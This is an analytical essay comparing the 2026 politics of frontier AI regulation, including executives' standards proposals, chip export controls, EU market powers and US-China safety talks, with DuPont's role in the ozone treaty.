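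The accord is a weak commitment. It is one page long, President Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that ignored it would face no penalty comparable to the ozone treaty's trade ban. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start.

Anthropic's delay also won some public agreement. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the company's call for guardrails. A company gives up less by supporting rules that would bind everyone than by delaying its own model, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of whether it would follow Anthropic's example without such rules.

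### The AI executives and DuPont

In June 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies made proposals that at first sight resemble DuPont's support for a worldwide limit on CFCs. They had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, at its summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a standards body led by the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set accepted testing standards, and warned governments not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

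By mid-July all three men had published detailed plans, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block the release of a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, which would start with voluntary reviews and might later make them mandatory. Altman proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release.

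DuPont had turned to international limits when it expected American ones, and these companies also faced intervention at home. By the time of the July article, the US government had twice restricted or delayed access to new models, once for Anthropic's and once for OpenAI's. The Trump administration publicly opposed heavy regulation, but officials admitted in private that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

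The companies also have a commercial reason to want the same rules everywhere. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that differing national laws would break up a uniform market and reduce its value. Their position resembles that of the American refrigerant makers, who backed a national law on HFCs after 13 states had passed their own, more closely than that of DuPont, which wanted limits to apply to its European competitors.

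Certification could favour the leaders over smaller companies. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated process. To illustrate, if certification cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Critics fear that rules meant to make AI safer would protect the biggest companies.

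The comparison with DuPont fails because a leading AI company has no similar substitute to sell. DuPont could sell a new chemical once governments restricted CFCs. A certified AI model is largely the same product its maker already sells, with tests added. Certification might make customers trust it more, but it doesn't create a new market as the ban on CFCs did.

The nearest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be an AI system as capable as a dangerous one, with strong evidence that it was safe. A company with such a system might profit from a ban on less safe ones. Lifland does not think developers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with the help of AI researchers. If he is right, a company that supports a halt to dangerous systems has nothing comparable to sell instead.

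The DuPont comparison therefore predicts that leading companies will support testing and licensing more readily than limits on what they can build. The July plans fit this prediction, since none called for a broad crackdown. Amodei's November proposals fit it less well, because they would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial release, and impose the 60-to-90-day wait. That wait would fall mainly on companies whose new models are well ahead of earlier ones, so a company that expects to lead would give up more than one that expects to follow. However, the rules would also stop rivals from overtaking the leader while it waited.

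Brookings, like Birdal on the ozone treaty, emphasizes enforcement. It warns that the companies would probably prefer purely technical standards, which would make them look accountable without making them so. It calls for governments and civil society to help write the rules and cites FATF as a model, because financial markets shun countries that break its standards. Wagman, who worked on those standards, also wants market access to depend on compliance.

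Altman's forum includes an incentive of this type. He wrote that the forum would make AI technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A country would then have a reason to join even if it cared little about safety. OpenAI and others who control the technology would also gain a great deal of power over who gets it.

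### What the United States could gain and what it could withhold

The United States may have a very large stake in AI safety. If restraint reduced by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country, it would save about 3.4 million American lives in expectation, close to the 3.7 million deaths that the EPA expected from ozone loss without controls. But nobody knows whether restraint by the United States alone would reduce the risk by one point, by much less, or at all. For CFCs, the EPA could estimate how much ozone American cuts would save.

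The United States leads China by only 6 to 12 months, which also limits what it could achieve alone. Lifland argues that development must be slowed for years, and that this probably requires international coordination. As with CFCs, acting alone would mainly delay the damage, and the delay would be shorter for AI unless the United States could also slow its rivals.

The US government does not act as though it expects to gain from restraint. Axios describes the administration as determined not to choke off innovation in the race against China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. As with methyl bromide, what matters is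 the stake the government recognises, and for AI that seems to be mainly the gain from winning.

America's main lever is its control over exports of advanced chips, which developers need to train and run frontier models. America tightened its restrictions on sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Amodei wants to go further and supports three chip bills, which Mowshowitz also favours.

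Chip controls differ from the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, which a country could escape by complying with the treaty. Amodei's plan is to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If China would face the controls whether or not it cooperated on safety, they would give it no direct reason to cooperate. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits, but it would then give up some of the lead they protect.

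The controls can also help by making a longer wait possible. In the example, suppose they increase the foreign rival's lag from 9 months to 15. If the domestic rival takes part, the leader can gain 60 by waiting 15 months, instead of 36 by waiting 9. This is an argument for combining chip controls with limits on American companies, which can otherwise use the extra time to build faster.

Withholding finished AI models gives the United States less power than withholding chips, because other countries can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. A country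 shut out of Altman's forum could use these models too.

Open-weight models also make restraint harder to maintain. A government can stop its country's factories from making more of a chemical, but a developer can't take back copies of a model it has published. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer's later restraint would do little to reduce the risk.

The European Union has more of the kind of leverage that the ozone treaty used. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. A company that wants European customers has to take such rules into account wherever it is based. Market access gives the EU less influence over systems that a company uses only to improve its own models, and such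 systems may pose the greatest danger. The EU could also harm itself by shutting out products that European businesses need.

None of these three players has the combination that the United States had on CFCs. The American government has leverage over chips but does not recognise a large stake in restraint. The EU can impose conditions on sales but does not decide how fast American and Chinese developers advance. China's government has called for coordination, and Chinese developers supply an alternative to American models. But those developers are behind the leaders, so China could not delay the first dangerous system by holding back alone.

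### The United States and China as a pair

The two countries together come closer to playing this part. If only they could build the most dangerous systems in the next few years, each might gain from both holding back even if no other country did anything, which would make k equal to 2. This is an inference from the theory, and it depends on how far behind the next country is. Chinese open-weight models could narrow that gap by giving other countries a starting point.

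The US and Chinese governments began to cooperate in September 2026 by agreeing to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

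Sharing testing methods and warnings is the easiest part of the problem, because each country gains from knowing about a dangerous failure in the other. Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but did not settle on a definition of superintelligence. Bessent said afterwards that they also agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A promise about military decisions still leaves both countries free to train more powerful models.

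These agreements look more like the Vienna Convention of 1985, which required no cuts, than like the Montreal Protocol. Exchanging information can prepare for a binding agreement, but it does not solve the problem that makes such an agreement necessary.

Conflict over chips could prevent the next step. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two sides left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new American curbs were among the threats to the improvement in relations. Chip controls, the main American source of leverage, are thus also one of the main sources of mistrust between the two countries that would have to cooperate.

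Some of the industry's plans would leave China out. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, according to a source who spoke to CNBC, Amodei proposed at the G7 lunch that democracies cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and exclude China. Such a coalition could set standards for its own companies and might keep its lead longer, but it would lack one of the two countries whose restraint matters most. Amodei's autumn plan does include coordination with China on safety.

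Wagman thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential but not sufficient, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20 to spread the rules. The ozone agreement spread in roughly this way, from a few large consumers to smaller countries. A US-China agreement on AI could spread the same way if the two countries shared control of something that others needed, such as chips or access to the best models.

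People who agree that the United States and China are both necessary still disagree about how to begin. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause and prefers to slow down while keeping the American lead.

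A country that pauses first gives up part of its lead, and its rival may use the time to catch up. If it instead insists on keeping its lead, its rival may refuse to accept a permanent disadvantage. American officials faced a milder version of this choice over CFCs in 1987. They saved the expensive cuts for the treaty, without having to fear that another country would build something irreversible during a few more months of negotiation.
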